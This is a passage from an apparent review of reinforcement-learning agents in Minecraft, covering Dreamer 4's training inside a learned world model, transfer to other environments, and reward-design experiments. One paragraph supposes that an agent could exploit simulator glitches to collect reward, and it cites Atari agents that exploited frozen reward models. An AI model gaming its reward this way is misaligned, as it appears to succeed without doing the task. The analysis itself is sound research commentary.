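Cai and colleagues then tested the agent in other 3D worlds without further training. A short set of rules translated its Minecraft actions; for example, "forward" moved a small robot car ten centimetres. Reinforcement learning in Minecraft made the agent better at collecting fruit in a research environment, rescuing injured people in a realistic simulation and driving the car to a ball.

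In one test with the car, a paper box hid the ball. The agent trained only by imitation reached the ball in 3 of 12 attempts, and the agent also trained with reinforcement learning reached it in 8 of 12. With so few attempts, two equally good agents could differ this much by chance about one time in ten. The improvement across three quite different environments is more convincing than any single test.

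In a white marble hallway, with the ball more than ten metres straight ahead, the car still repeatedly stopped and spun round. In the rescue simulation, the agent couldn't open doors because it had not learned to do so in Minecraft. Training made the agent better at finding and reaching objects, which is useful in many games, but this is not evidence that a designer's preferences about style would transfer in the same way.

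### Practising inside a learned simulator

All these attempts required a running copy of the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) avoided this with Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a world model, which is a network that predicts what the game will show after a given action by the player.

The data came from OpenAI's earlier work on VPT. It consists of 2,541 hours of contractors playing Minecraft, with their keyboard and mouse actions and a log of events such as crafting a pickaxe. Training has three stages:

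1. The world model learns to continue the recorded videos, given the players' actions.
2. A policy clones what players did in each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. A reward model learns to predict when a player completes a task, using the event log as its labels.
3. The policy practises in imagined attempts that begin at moments from the recordings. The world model predicts the result of each action, and the reward model scores it.

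The second stage needs a reward model because the simulator predicts only what is on the screen and has no inventory to check. In the real game, a simple rule could check for an iron pickaxe. Learning inside a simulator therefore replaces an exact reward with a learned one, which can be wrong.

In the third stage, another small network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. Training divides the imagined steps into $D^+$, where the outcome was at least as good as this estimate, and $D^-$, where it was worse. The policy then minimises

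$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\log\pi(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\log\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{prior}})$$

The first term makes the better actions more likely, and the second makes the worse ones less likely. The last term is a KL penalty averaged over all the steps, with the cloned policy as $\pi_{\mathrm{prior}}$. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the two groups have equal weight whatever their sizes, which helps when successes are rare. If 100 steps went well and 900 badly, each good step counts nine times as much as each bad one.

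### Diamonds without playing the game

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in the real game over 1,000 attempts of 60 minutes each. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each agent obtained an item. The first two agents were trained only to clone recorded play, and the second started from the world model's network.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning from the world model | With imagined practice |
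|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without any practice in the real game, but it did so in only seven of 1,000 attempts. The rise in its success rate for the iron pickaxe, from 16.9% to 29.0%, is better evidence that imagined practice helped. When the agent made a stone pickaxe, it also did so faster, in an average of 6.7 minutes instead of 8.9.

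More than half of the improvement in making iron pickaxes came before any reinforcement learning. Learning to predict the game's videos gave the network features that also helped it imitate players. In a preference experiment, researchers who compare the final agent only with an ordinary clone could easily mistake a gain from a better base agent for an effect of the preferences.

People also supplied the plan that the agent followed during the test, a fixed list of 25 steps that began with mining ten logs and ended with mining diamonds. The list matters because the agent discounts future reward by 0.3% per time step, so a reward one minute (1,200 time steps) away counts for only about 3% of its full value.

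Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT's cloned agent, but that figure includes video that OpenAI filtered out before training. The cloned agent trained on about 70,000 hours, which makes the difference closer to 28 times. VPT's later agent found diamonds far more often, but it had practised in the real game.

### What the simulator saves and what it gets wrong

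The simulator removes the need to run the game during training, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation required. On one high-end graphics processor, it produces about 21 frames a second, almost the same speed as Minecraft itself. Generating many attempts together may be more efficient, but training the world model took at least 256 of Google's AI chips. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated, notes that this world model is also slower to sample from than earlier Dreamer models.

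A more certain advantage is that practice can begin at any recorded moment. An agent learning to smelt iron can start with the ore already in its inventory, instead of playing for 15 minutes to get it. This could also have helped the Bleeding Edge agent if the recordings contained runs from the right-hand side of the island to the right jumppad.

The method still requires many hours of recorded play, but most of the recordings don't need to include button presses. With button presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model achieved 85% of the benefit of having them for every hour by one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit by another.

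A person tested the accuracy of Dreamer 4's simulator by attempting 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft simulator tested. The earlier simulator sometimes added large structures the player had never built. Dreamer 4's simulator still has two important faults. It uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a crafting table may not be in the same place when the agent turns back to it, and items in the inventory sometimes change or become unclear.

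Errors like these could lead to a new kind of reward hacking. Suppose a stack of planks in the simulator sometimes turns into iron ingots when the agent opens and closes its inventory. The reward model would score this as success, and the agent would learn to keep opening its inventory. Neither the world model nor the reward model is corrected against the real game during imagined practice. Atari agents learned to exploit reward models that were frozen in a similar way.

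Hafner and colleagues trained the world model's predictions on ordinary play rather than on the clips selected for success, since a simulator trained mostly on successes would predict success too often. They also prevented the model from using the agent's current task, so that it had to base its predictions on the agent's actions. They tested the agent in the real game, so the reported gains can't come from simulator errors. But they don't report how often an attempt that succeeded in the simulator would have failed in Minecraft.

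Researchers could train the reward model on a designer's preferences instead of the event log. The agent could then learn the designer's preferred style of play without a running game, but Hafner and colleagues did not try this.

### Giving a trained agent a new reward

A small Minecraft project shows how hard it can be to change an agent's behavior by changing its reward. The researchers started from VPT agents and tried three new rewards. Their results are weak evidence because they are mostly descriptions of what the agents did, but the rewards are instructive.

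The first reward was for survival and exploration. The agent gained 100 points for finding a new type of landscape and lost 300 for dying. Staying alive earned only 0.0002 points per step, or about 14 points an hour, so the reward mainly favored exploration. Agents often died at night and restarted by day, which gave them little practice in the dark, so the team also started 70% of attempts at night. The resulting agent reportedly explored new areas and avoided monsters, but the team changed the reward and starting times together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

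The second reward function rewarded the agent for collecting items but not for eating or finding shelter. The researchers hoped that the agent would learn to survive because a dead agent can't collect anything. It gathered items well but kept dying from hunger or at night. A designer who wants an agent to look after itself probably can't rely on it learning to do so from a reward for something else.

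The third experiment trained an agent in five phases to make an iron sword, using a KL penalty to preserve what it had learned in the previous phase. The team tried penalties of very different strengths, but the agent either kept its old behaviour or wandered at random, and made no real progress. The researchers suggest that it had acquired an internal goal that persisted despite the new reward.

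A simpler explanation is that the agent had too little practice. Each phase lasted 10,000 game ticks in ten copies of Minecraft, or less than an hour and a half of play in total, a tiny fraction of what VPT's reinforcement learning used. The reward may also have been faulty. The agent lost 0.1 points per tick and 50 points for dying. Minecraft runs at 20 ticks a second, so 25 seconds of unsuccessful play lost as many points as dying. If death ended the attempt, dying at once would lose fewer points than playing for longer than that without finding anything.

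### When a written rule is enough

A coded rule works well when a designer cares only about a result and the game records that result reliably. The rule takes almost no effort to apply and always gives the same result the same score. People would have needed about 1,800 hours just to watch one of Cai and colleagues' training runs at normal speed.

An accurate check of the result can still miss how the agent achieved it. Hafner and colleagues found that VPT's cloned agent obtained some of its iron ore and other items through lucky accidents, such as a monster exploding or a chest that already contained them. A rule that checks only the inventory would count this the same as mining the ore.

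The reward in Cai and colleagues' experiments also ignores how the agent reaches its target. An agent that breaks through the wall of a village house gets the same reward as one that walks round it. A designer could add penalties for broken walls and trampled crops, but would have to think of each problem or discover it by watching the agent. Cai and colleagues also found that their agent rarely used a shield against monsters or jumped across gaps, even where this would have helped. It may have learned these skills from the recordings, but the reward didn't specifically encourage them.

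Some requests, including many of those in the Playhouse, are hard to turn into a coded rule. A designer who can write a rule can check it by training an agent on it and watching some of the highest-scoring attempts. If those attempts contain a fault that is easy to describe, such as a broken wall, changing the rule probably takes less work than collecting preferences. Preferences become more useful when the designer can see that one successful attempt is better than another but can't write down why. The rule could then filter out the failures, so that people compare only the successes. None of the five agents' developers describe trying this combination.
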